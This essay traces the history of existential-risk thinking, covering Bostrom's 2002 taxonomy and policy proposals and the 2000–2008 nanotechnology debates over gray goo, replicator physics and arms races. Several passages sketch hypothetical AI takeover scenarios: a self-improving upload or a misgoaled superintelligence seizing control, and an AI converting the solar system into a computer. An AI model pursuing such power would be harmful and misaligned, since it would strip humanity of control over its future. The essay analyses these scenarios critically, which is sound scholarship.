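Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Nor would a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, although it might be terminal for the cities involved. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) explains that in a 2008 version of the grid, Bostrom described the scope of these risks as "transgenerational", because they affect everyone who could ever live.

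Bostrom counted a bad outcome as a risk if it had some probability on the best available evidence, even if it later turned out to be impossible. His example was the first atomic bomb test, which some of the scientists worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not, but Bostrom still called the test the first existential risk that people had created.

Bostrom thought existential risks needed separate treatment because people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but humanity could not recover from an existential disaster and try again. He also expected markets to provide too little protection, because a country that pays to reduce the danger protects every other country as well, and future generations, who have the most to lose, cannot contribute.

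### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper":

- *Bangs.* Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- *Crunches.* Human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
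- *Shrieks.* People or machines reach a posthuman condition, but it is only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- *Whimpers.* A posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses almost everything worth valuing.

A crunch might follow a war if the survivors could not rebuild industry because earlier generations had used up the easily extracted coal and oil. It might also result from a fundamentalist world government that uses surveillance or mind control to prevent rebellion and progress. Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs.

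He gave shrieks a "substantial probability". In his first example, somebody uploads their mind before anyone has built a human-level AI. The upload makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to improve itself further, and prevents anyone else from doing the same. The world then reflects one person's preferences. A superintelligence with faulty goals could produce a similar result, as could a small group that controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals badly.

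Evolution is the main cause of whimpers in Bostrom's scheme. An appendix gives the argument in eleven steps, which come down to these:

1. Uploads and AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, so they can evolve much faster than people.
2. Some of them spend part of their resources on things that we value but that are not economically useful. Bostrom called them "hobbyists".
3. Others spend everything on production and on making more copies, and gradually outcompete the hobbyists.
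4. The winners might do nothing that we would value, and might not even be conscious.
5. Society could protect the hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but any society that refused to do so would grow faster and take over.
6. Only a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, could therefore prevent this outcome. It might be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

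The argument depends partly on property rights. If owners could keep what they had even across interstellar distances, the hobbyists would survive with a smaller share of the total. The remedy is also awkward because the paper elsewhere describes a stable world government as a cause of crunches and shrieks. Whether a singleton prevents one kind of existential disaster or is itself another kind depends on its values.

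### Why nanotechnology came first

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered disease
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or gray goo
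7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he agreed with Drexler that a destructive replicator would be easier to develop than a defence against it and hard for governments to control. He thought there would probably be a period when one malicious person with the technology could destroy the biosphere. Even good defences against terrorists would leave the danger of war between states, for which he cited Gubrud's argument about unstable arms races.

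Bostrom ranked gray goo only sixth because he thought, like Drexler, that careful engineering could prevent accidents. But he added that military use could make them more likely, as it had with nuclear technology. The science behind nuclear power stations, which cannot destroy the planet, also led to thousands of warheads on hair-trigger alert and a continuing risk of accidental war. A government might even keep its weapons somewhat out of control on purpose, to make its threats more frightening.

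For superintelligence, Bostrom used a version of the story that Yudkowsky had heard from Minsky, in which an AI turns the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem. He described the mistake in Yudkowsky's terms, as wrongly making a subgoal into a supergoal. He considered this less likely than nuclear war or the shutdown of a simulation we live in, but did not explain why. He based the simulation risk on his own argument that future civilisations might run so many simulations of their ancestors that most minds like ours would be simulated.

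The ranking covers only extinction, so AI's fourth place in it does not mean that AI came fourth among his concerns overall. Superintelligence also plays a part in most of his shrieks. However, he gave almost no weight to the kind of war between people and robots shown in films.

The fifth entry had a recent precedent. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones, and then published their work. Bostrom thought dangerous results in nanotechnology would be just as hard to keep secret.

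Natural hazards are near the bottom because they are rare. By his figures, an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 0.02 per cent per century. An impact that killed everyone would probably require a larger object and so be rarer still.

### At least 25 per cent

Bostrom thought that giving existential disaster a probability below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame for this probability, although he expected the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries to come from technology. The figure covers all four classes of existential risk, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone.

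Bostrom described two ways to reach such an estimate. The direct way is to assign a probability to each disaster, add them up and subtract the total from one. This works only if each figure is the chance that this disaster is the one that happens. Otherwise the total can exceed 100 per cent. Ten independent risks of 15 per cent each add up to 150 per cent, but the chance of escaping all ten is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20 per cent. The reviewer of Leslie's book had complained that it made no proper calculation of this kind. Bostrom made none either, and gave no separate figures for the items on his list.

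The indirect way relies on general facts about the world, such as that astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations. Something must therefore make it very unlikely that a lifeless planet will produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter. If it comes early, for example at the origin of life, humanity has already passed it. If it comes late, most civilisations like ours may destroy themselves. This is why Bostrom thought that finding traces of independent life on another planet would be bad news, especially if the life was fairly advanced.

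Films and novels might also mislead people about which disasters are likely. Humanity rarely dies out without warning in fiction, because that makes a poor story, so sudden extinction may seem less plausible than it is.

These arguments give little support to the 25 per cent figure. Bostrom said that we could not learn much from the Great Filter without knowing more about how life evolved, and that the evidence on how people misjudge risk was ambiguous. He had rejected the doomsday argument as applied to our situation. His simulation argument gave more reason for pessimism, but no percentage for disaster. The figure was mostly his own judgement, and he called it a "subjective opinion". He added that even a probability of about 1 per cent would justify serious attention, a claim that depends much less on his forecasts.

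### Why a world without progress would count as a disaster

Unlike Leslie's catalogue, Bostrom's definition depends on transhumanist values. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the first wave of research on existential risk to transhumanism, and the class of crunches shows the connection most clearly. The reasoning is as follows:

1. A permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential is an existential disaster.
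2. Becoming posthuman is a large part of that potential.
3. People can become posthuman only with advanced technology.
4. A permanent end to technological progress would therefore be an existential disaster, even if everybody went on living well.

Bostrom concluded that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential risk would be "nil". This follows from his definition and needs no evidence about the world. The argument depends mostly on a claim about value. If people stopped inventing things, remained healthy and free for fifty million years, and then died out peacefully, his definition would put that outcome in the same category of disaster as a replicator plague. Somebody who thinks that good human lives contain most of what is worth having would regard it as a great success. Bostrom does not argue against that view in the paper.

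One of his own examples, "technological arrest", is also hard to classify. In this scenario, the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that nobody ever manages it. But if people could never have become posthuman, they have not lost any potential, because they never had as much as they hoped.

The argument does not count against a temporary halt, since a crunch has to be permanent. Bostrom considered a further premise that would count against one, namely that a desirable future must include many of the people then alive. On that premise, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a kind of shriek, because it would come too late for most of them. He said the premise raised a profound problem about value, which he did not try to resolve.

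One can also defend technology without mentioning posthumans, since people need rockets to deflect asteroids and laboratories to make vaccines. This case is weaker because, by Bostrom's account, natural risks are far smaller than the ones people create. Someone who cared only about survival over the next few centuries might therefore accept the natural risks to avoid the artificial ones.

A definition based on extinction alone would avoid much of this dispute. People with very different values can agree that everyone dying would be terrible, and they can tell whether it has happened. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* wrote that extinction leaves out many bad outcomes "but is at least concrete". Bostrom conceded that nobody can say which outcomes are shrieks without first knowing what is desirable. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves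 (2023) still found the notion unclear and asked whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

Those outcomes matter, though, because a tyranny that could never end would be among the worst things that could happen, even without extinction. It is also unclear whose extinction should count. If it is the human species, then a future in which people gladly turn themselves into something better is a disaster. If it is all intelligent life from Earth, then an AI that kills everyone and carries on alone doesn't count as a disaster, because the AI is itself intelligent life from Earth. For this reason, Bostrom's fourth bang doesn't strictly fit his own definition of a bang, and he needed the clause about potential to cover it.

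A list that named human extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny separately would cover most of what worried Bostrom without requiring anyone to want to become posthuman, though it would need an exception for people who choose to change. Bostrom kept the broader idea, and his 2013 restatement, which the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes, refers to "potential for desirable future development".

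*Democratising Risk* criticises such definitions as "techno-utopian" and describes them as still the most popular. By contrast, an essay on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with existential risks, calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat and overlooks the opportunities that radical change might bring.

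### Differential technological development

Most of Bostrom's recommendations require strong governments, whereas the early Extropians had wanted to get rid of governments. He wanted countries to share the cost of reducing existential risk, and said respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act. Some measures would be cheap, such as mapping asteroids and appointing a public watchdog for dangerous physics experiments.

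Bostrom agreed with Drexler and Vinge that a ban on a profitable technology would probably fail. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but a single violation involving replicators could be fatal. He thought governments could still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He called this policy differential technological development, which means slowing the use of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, governments should support vaccines and sensors while delaying the spread of biological weapons.

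The policy assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous. The mousepox researchers were working on pest control, and Drexler's engineers would have to build hostile replicators to test a shield against them. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that better intelligence would also help evil people and that dictators could use surveillance, but he thought both were worth promoting on balance. If a technology helped attack and defence equally, he favoured developing it in countries "we identify as responsible", a judgement that other countries would be unlikely to accept.

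Bans can fail and delays can still work, because a restriction that somebody eventually breaks may hold back a weapon until the defence is ready. A five-year delay is long enough if the defence takes four years, but achieves little if it takes six. The policy therefore depends on accurate estimates of how long the defence will take.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to the two technologies that worried transhumanists most. He thought people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". If superintelligence arrived first, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology, shortening the dangerous period before defences were ready. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had planned his race on similar grounds, and repeated the argument on the Extropians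 list two weeks before Bostrom posted his paper.

Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance by itself but only 5 per cent if a friendly superintelligence helps to manage it.

| Order | Calculation | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 0.80 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Nanotechnology first | 0.70 × 0.80 | 56% |

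The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous in both cases. If developers have to hurry to finish it first, they may have less time to get its goals right. In this example, the advantage disappears once haste raises the danger of superintelligence from 20 to about 41 per cent.

Bostrom could have answered that delay has its own dangers. If nanotechnology came first, its computers would make Yudkowsky's brute-force AI possible, and people might build a superintelligence they did not understand well. Bostrom allowed one exception to his preferred order. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so anyone who thought superintelligence should start from a human mind might want nanotechnology first.

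In April 2001 Eugene Leitl wanted everyone to wait until they were ready before running the race, and compared the people who favoured it to parents who let their children play "soccer on a minefield". Yudkowsky answered with a choice between two plans. The first carries a 20 per cent risk. The second has a 1 per cent chance of removing all risk and a 99 per cent chance of leading to a 60 per cent risk, because rogue groups would develop the technology in secret. The second plan is clearly worse, with a total risk of 59.4 per cent.

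That result depends on Yudkowsky's figure of 1 per cent for the chance that restraint would succeed. If the chance were more than two in three, the total risk would fall below 20 per cent and Leitl's plan would be better. It was fair of Yudkowsky to ask why slowing down would reduce risk, but his own figures were only an illustration.

### Force as a last resort

Bostrom's most controversial recommendation was that powerful countries should be ready to use force before anyone had attacked them. He imagined a situation in which a leading laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler. Designs for dangerous replicators were already on the Internet, nobody had a reliable defence, and other laboratories were close to building assemblers too. He argued that an assembler would eventually reach a hate group or a lone psychopath who would use it to destroy the biosphere.

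He thought governments in this situation would have to monitor everyone closely and limit the use of assemblers for a time, but would not need to ban them. He hoped most countries would agree. Those that refused would face persuasion, then threats and finally a pre-emptive strike. He argued that a country which went ahead without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, because this would put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The attackers should use no more force than necessary, and might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked.

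In the example, everyone knows the danger is real and the defence is not ready, whereas real governments would have only forecasts. Bostrom's definition makes this worse, because it counts a disaster as an existential risk if the evidence at the time allowed for it, even if the disaster later proves physically impossible. A government could therefore start a war over a fear as mistaken as the one that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The possibility of a strike would also give other countries a reason to hide their laboratories and work faster. *Democratising Risk* criticises an approach that, by its account, includes the idea that avoiding existential catastrophe may justify "exceptional actions".

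Bostrom answered part of this in advance. He limited the case to situations in which doing nothing would lead to catastrophe "with high probability". He also pointed out that governments could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might kill everyone. If his assumptions hold, his conclusion is hard to reject. But he did not say who should decide whether they hold, or how anyone could check that decision before the missiles were launched.

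### Maxipok

The paper ends with a rule of thumb that Bostrom called maxipok. Under this rule, people should do whatever makes an "okay outcome" most likely, and Bostrom counted any future without an existential disaster as okay. He contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the worst result of every action is that everyone dies soon. Under maximin, people should therefore choose whatever is best if the end is near.

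Bostrom thought maxipok would help people set priorities, because moral effort tends to go to projects that make people feel good. Existential risks cause hardly any suffering today, so reducing them brings little of that satisfaction. He also thought money would go further in a neglected field. A million dollars would make a vast difference to existential risk research but would be "a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace. His later paper *Astronomical Waste* argued that "the chief goal for utilitarians should be to reduce existential risk", because of the enormous number of future lives at stake. LessWrong's *existential risk* page traces the site's interest in the subject to this argument.

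Some people disagreed that the distant future should come first. In a 2007 exchange on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, one writer described an opponent as "placing more value on solving immediate problems" and much less weight on the claim that existential risk should be the overriding priority. Taken literally, maxipok would require choosing a policy with an 80 per cent chance of an okay outcome over one with a 79.9 per cent chance that also ended world poverty. Bostrom answered that the rule was only a first suggestion, since people clearly have other moral aims.

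The definition of "okay" causes a harder problem. Suppose one policy offers a 60 per cent chance of a good posthuman civilisation and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Another offers a 50 per cent chance of the same civilisation and a 50 per cent chance that people will live contentedly for as long as the Earth lasts but never become posthuman. Under Maxipok, the first policy is better, because permanent contentment and extinction count equally as failures. Somebody who used the same rule but counted only extinction as a disaster would choose the second policy, which carries no risk of extinction.

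## Nanotechnology: from accident to deliberate misuse, 2000–2008

In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, took the transhumanists' fears to a general audience in a long essay for *Wired*. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) argued that people should give up some kinds of research altogether. Over the next eight years, many of those who replied to him came to see a gray goo accident as unlikely and to worry about weapons instead, as Bostrom already did.

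### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy's alarm began in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage about people who come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, although the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. The following summer, a physicist told Joy that electronics made from single molecules was now practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation*, which had left him calm in the 1980s, and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its warnings.

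Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because all three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Like Drexler, he thought these technologies would not need the rare materials that nuclear weapons do, so small groups or individuals with the right knowledge could use them. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Joy repeated Drexler's account of gray goo and thought it could start with a laboratory accident. But he was at least as worried about deliberate use. He argued that an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because engineers could design a device to affect only one region or one genetically distinct group. Gubrud, by contrast, had thought such weapons would endanger their makers.

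Joy rejected active shields because a shield might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the life it was supposed to protect. He concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States, which had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons on the reasoning that they take great effort to create but are easy to copy. Relinquishment would require inspectors to monitor laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and scientists to take an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

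Biological weapons are a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biological weapons also had little commercial value, while Joy expected nanotechnology to be enormously profitable.

Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety issues were settled.

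### Replies from the transhumanists

Max More answered Joy within weeks. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject and called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian state to enforce and would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. He accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that could replicate in the wild.

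In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle similarly expected that a ban would fail, and that it would slow responsible groups working on defences more than it slowed anyone else. They quoted Glenn Reynolds, who pointed to a British law of 1875 that had barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds thought this was why German missiles hit London "rather than the other way around". Reynolds's argument puts too much weight on one law, since the German missiles came from a military programme and the British government remained free to start its own.

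How well a ban would work depends on how hard it is to build the first assembler. A secret laboratory needs instruments, money and skilled chemists, and secrecy makes these harder to get. If Billy Brown was right that even a specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, a ban might delay one for a long time. But neither a ban nor a voluntary code would stop a few people who could build one cheaply. Joy later moved closer to his critics' position, saying in late 2003 that the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should "give the good guys a head start".

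More turned his objections into a general rule, the Proactionary Principle. It grew out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held in February 2004. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, lists Freitas, Kurzweil and Christine Peterson among the keynote participants. The rule was meant to replace the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires people to show that a technology is safe before they use it. The 2004 wording, as quoted in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle*, calls the freedom to innovate "highly valuable, even critical" and asks anyone proposing a restriction to do the following:

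- Judge risks by the available science and not by popular perception.
- Count the cost of the restriction, including the benefits it would prevent.
- Keep the measure in proportion to the risk.

In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) asked the Extropians' list for comments on a revised version of the principle, which he said was central to a book he was writing. Econlib (2007) quotes two of its detailed rules. One requires people to treat technological and natural risks on the same basis. The other, "triage", gives known and proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones.

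The triage rule is a poor guide to extinction risks. Nobody can prove in advance that a technology will end humanity, so malaria would always take precedence over a replicator plague, however likely the plague became. Proportionality supports the opposite priority, because even a small chance of killing everyone is a very large risk. Bostrom would have agreed with More about counting the benefits of technology, but the approach in his paper on existential risk requires acting before there is proof.

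### Why fast replicators would be hot

Soon after Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex, worked through the physics of how fast gray goo could spread. He published the results in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians list, found the title opaque and had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000) he thanked Freitas for "hard numbers" in a debate that had mostly been about generalities.

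The smallest replicator Freitas considered plausible would have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds, a tenth of the time Drexler had assumed. The descendants of one such machine could convert the carbon in every living thing into more replicators in a little over two hours if nothing slowed them down.

The designs of the time used far more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make the machines copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly. They would also need about a month to spread around the world on the wind from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. An accident would normally start in one place, but an attacker could choose many, so travel time gives much less protection against an attack.

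Waste heat would limit how fast nanomachines could turn living matter into more machines. Freitas estimated that this process would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. If too many machines worked at once, they would cook the living matter they were using or boil the water in it. They could avoid this by working more slowly, but the Earth would still get warmer.

His best-known figure is that replicators which warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. A short calculation gives nearly the same answer:

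1. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10^15 kilograms.
2. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, converting them releases 5 × 10^23 joules.
3. In Freitas's model, an Earth 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more into space.
4. At that rate, losing the heat takes 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months.

A hotter planet loses heat faster, so the replicators can work faster if avoiding detection is not a constraint. The table shows the same calculation for other temperatures and for machines a thousand times more efficient.

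| Warming | Time at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Time at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C, when water boils | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |

The argument's main weakness is in the last column. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and replicators that efficient could finish before anyone organised a response. Freitas answered that nobody had a design that came close, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient.

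The 20-month estimate may also be too long. Freitas counted the heat for all living matter, but by his own figures only 23 per cent of it is carbon, so machines made mostly of carbon would weigh less than a quarter as much. Counting only the heat from building those machines shortens the estimate to between four and five months, which is still long enough to notice.

Heat would also slow the replicators early. If they doubled every 100 seconds and warmed the Earth by no more than 19°C, they would reach the heat limit after converting about 0.001 per cent of living matter. They could reach that point within three hours, but the remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Defenders would therefore have time to save nearly all living matter, if they were watching for replicators and already had a way to fight them.

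### What to watch for

Freitas recommended that satellites continuously scan the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots. He also wanted a research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in non-biological hardware. He defined artificial life as replicators that forage for themselves, and he would have allowed computer simulations to continue.

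Satellites would not be enough, because replicators might first consume something other than living matter. Freitas considered machines that fed on methane under the seabed, grew on bare rock, or used carbon dioxide and sunlight in the air. The airborne ones would leave defenders the least time to respond. In his example, they would block 1 per cent of sunlight after nearly two days and all of it about three and a half hours later. Defenders would need to sample the air, sea and soil for the machines themselves.

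He found deliberate attacks harder to stop. An intelligent attacker would let the machines multiply quietly, then order them all to stop copying themselves and start killing. While the machines were multiplying, defenders would have three advantages. They could have a large stockpile of their own machines ready, those machines could concentrate on fighting, and disabling a complicated device takes less effort than building one. Once the killing started, only the stockpile would keep its full value.

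To find such machines in time, Freitas imagined 10^21 microscopic monitors, with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres, permanently patrolling the Earth and inspecting every cell except bacteria about once a year. This was a quantified version of Drexler's active shield, a kind of defence that Joy called "outlandishly dangerous". Freitas's defensive machines would ideally not replicate, so they could not multiply out of control, but whoever controlled them would have a device inside every human body.

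### The Foresight guidelines

Other people tried to make accidents impossible by design. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation held a workshop in Monterey, California, where Drexler, Merkle, Peterson, Reynolds and other participants drafted rules for developers of molecular nanotechnology. They modelled the rules on the voluntary guidelines that biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Joy joined a discussion of a later draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Version 3.7 included insurance discounts for developers who complied.

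The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The other technical rules, some of which Drexler had suggested in 1986, are mostly ways to prevent such replication or to limit the damage if it happens.

| Rule | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|
| Artificial fuel or "vitamins" | The machine needs a substance that does not exist in nature, so it cannot run outside the factory |
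| Broadcast instructions | The machine depends on a transmission to copy itself, so operators can stop it by switching off the transmitter |
| No mutation outside sealed laboratories | Any error in copying an encrypted blueprint scrambles it |
| Shared control signals | Signals run through the whole device, so a detached part does nothing |
| Termination dates | The machine stops working after a set time |
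| Audit trails | Each replicating system leaves a record that investigators can trace |

Encryption is meant to keep machines from evolving their way around the other safeguards. Evolution works through small changes that organisms usually survive. In a suitably encrypted blueprint, a single error makes the whole decoded blueprint nonsense, so the copy cannot function or reproduce. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether cells had evolved a similar defense against viruses. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he thought the rules as a whole might be "a bit too cautious".

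The guidelines leave finished products unrestricted unless they threaten global security, but limit the tools for developing them to people who agree to the guidelines. In June 2000, Zyvex became the first company to support the guidelines, and its president wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require grant recipients to pledge compliance.

These are sensible precautions for careful engineers, and combining them makes accidents less likely. A machine that needs a fuel absent from its surroundings, a distant transmitter and an intact blueprint is very unlikely to survive by chance. But the precautions don't stop somebody who deliberately leaves them out. The drafters rejected bans because a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent. The same objection applies to a voluntary code, though a code allows everyone else to work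 on defences.

In 2003 the guidelines nearly influenced American law. The House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. By then, one of the country's most famous chemists was telling the public that assemblers could not exist.

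### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Richard Smalley gave two reasons why a robot could not build things atom by atom. Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, and he strongly supported research on nanoscale materials. If he was right, neither gray goo nor a nanowar fought with assemblers could happen, and Yudkowsky had been racing against a danger that did not exist.

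Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler's fingers could not all fit around the site of a reaction. When an atom forms a bond, the atoms around it also shift, so he thought that an assembler would have to control all of them at once. This would require many fingers, each made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection was that the atoms in a finger would bond to the atom they were carrying, so the finger might be unable to let go.

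Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he argued that such "magic fingers" were unnecessary and had never been part of any technical proposal. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule, bring it to the right place and let ordinary chemical forces form the bond, without having to control each neighbouring atom separately. The assembler's tool could release the molecule if the product bound it more strongly than the tool did. Drexler's example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that joins amino acids into proteins in a specified order.

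The argument continued in December in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in a chemistry magazine. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he said enzymes need water, so a machine that used them could make only the sorts of things that living cells make, not steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water or enzymes, more like a factory with conveyors and robotic arms. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, and accused Drexler and his supporters of having "scared our children".

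Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, which his design did not use. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote in June of that year that no scientist had been willing to endorse it. But Smalley's last objection remained. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build proteins, but not that other machines could build diamond parts quickly and reliably, let alone copies of themselves. In 2006, the National Research Council reached a similar position in the study Congress had ordered, concluding that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems.

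Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, worried about safety and predicted that denying both the promise and the peril of the technology would backfire. Somebody who believes assemblers are impossible has no reason to plan defences against them.

### Factories without free-roaming machines

In June 2004 Drexler himself told people to worry less about gray goo. In their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix distinguished a manufacturing system that can make more manufacturing systems from a tiny machine that operates in the open and copies itself. *Engines of Creation* had largely combined the two ideas, but Phoenix and Drexler argued that industry needed only the first.

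Their alternative was a nanofactory, which would contain enormous numbers of molecular tools fixed in place. The tools would make small parts and join them into larger ones until the product was finished. People would supply the materials, power and instructions. The Foresight Institute compared a tool removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. A nanofactory could make another nanofactory, but only if somebody instructed it to.

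This strengthened the 1991 argument that engineers would have no more reason to build a free-living replicator than a car that forages for fuel, because they would not need one even as a step towards something else. Phoenix and Drexler conceded that somebody could still build one "with great difficulty and little incentive", and wanted governments to prohibit it. The Foresight Institute then rewrote its guidelines to say that designs for molecular manufacturing should not use self-replicating machines.

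The change reduced the risk of accidents, but production could still grow exponentially. If a nanofactory could copy itself in an hour, as some supporters expected, one factory would become 2^24, or almost 17 million, in a day, given enough material and energy. Unlike the uncontrolled replicators Drexler had described earlier, these factories would multiply on command, which is what a government preparing for war would want. Phoenix and Drexler drew the same conclusion, and wrote that people should consider the dangers mainly in the context of "military competition and arms control".

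### Cheap weapons

Phoenix and Mike Treder had founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study these dangers. The centre argued that accidental gray goo was impossible at any stage of development, because a working replicator would need five abilities in one small device: moving around, protecting itself from chemicals and sunlight, carrying and reading its own blueprint, breaking down whatever it found into usable ingredients, and building a copy. A nanofactory's tools would have only the last. "Impossible" is too strong, because the argument depends on everyone choosing to build nanofactories, but nobody is likely to combine all five abilities by mistake.

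The centre also saw little reason for an army to want gray goo, since a controllable weapon would serve most purposes better. But gray goo might be useful for blackmail, and the centre worried that hobbyists might release it for the same reasons that people release computer viruses.

The centre suggested that such a weapon could be the size of the smallest insects, about a fifth of a millimetre long, and could find people and inject them with poison. It also suggested that 50 billion of them would fit in a suitcase, but 50 billion cubes of that size take up 0.4 cubic metres, about as much as four big suitcases. One big suitcase would still hold more than ten billion. The estimate does not cover how so small a machine would find its way to a person or get enough energy to do it.

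The centre's argument about arms races does not depend on such exotic devices. Like the 1991 book, the centre expected armies to go from prototype to mass production very quickly. Rivals could not tell what weapons an army had, because the same factory could make bicycles and missiles. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require a large industry that satellites can see. They also ruin what they hit, whereas precise weapons might let an attacker capture a country intact. Each of these differences makes a surprise attack more tempting or harder to anticipate. The centre also expected many more countries to have nanofactories than have nuclear weapons.

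In a 2008 chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, Phoenix and Treder said they thought molecular manufacturing could cause a global catastrophe, though they did not think existing nanoscale products could do so by themselves. Their main concerns included war and an unstable arms race, and they were less concerned about runaway replicators.

Gubrud's paper had covered much of this eleven years earlier, but his most extreme case relied on replicators that doubled every fifteen minutes. Phoenix and Treder assumed only fast, cheap factories. Brown's old objection that somebody has to design whatever a factory makes still applies to their forecast. If design remained slow, rivals would have more time to learn about each other's weapons and prepare for them.

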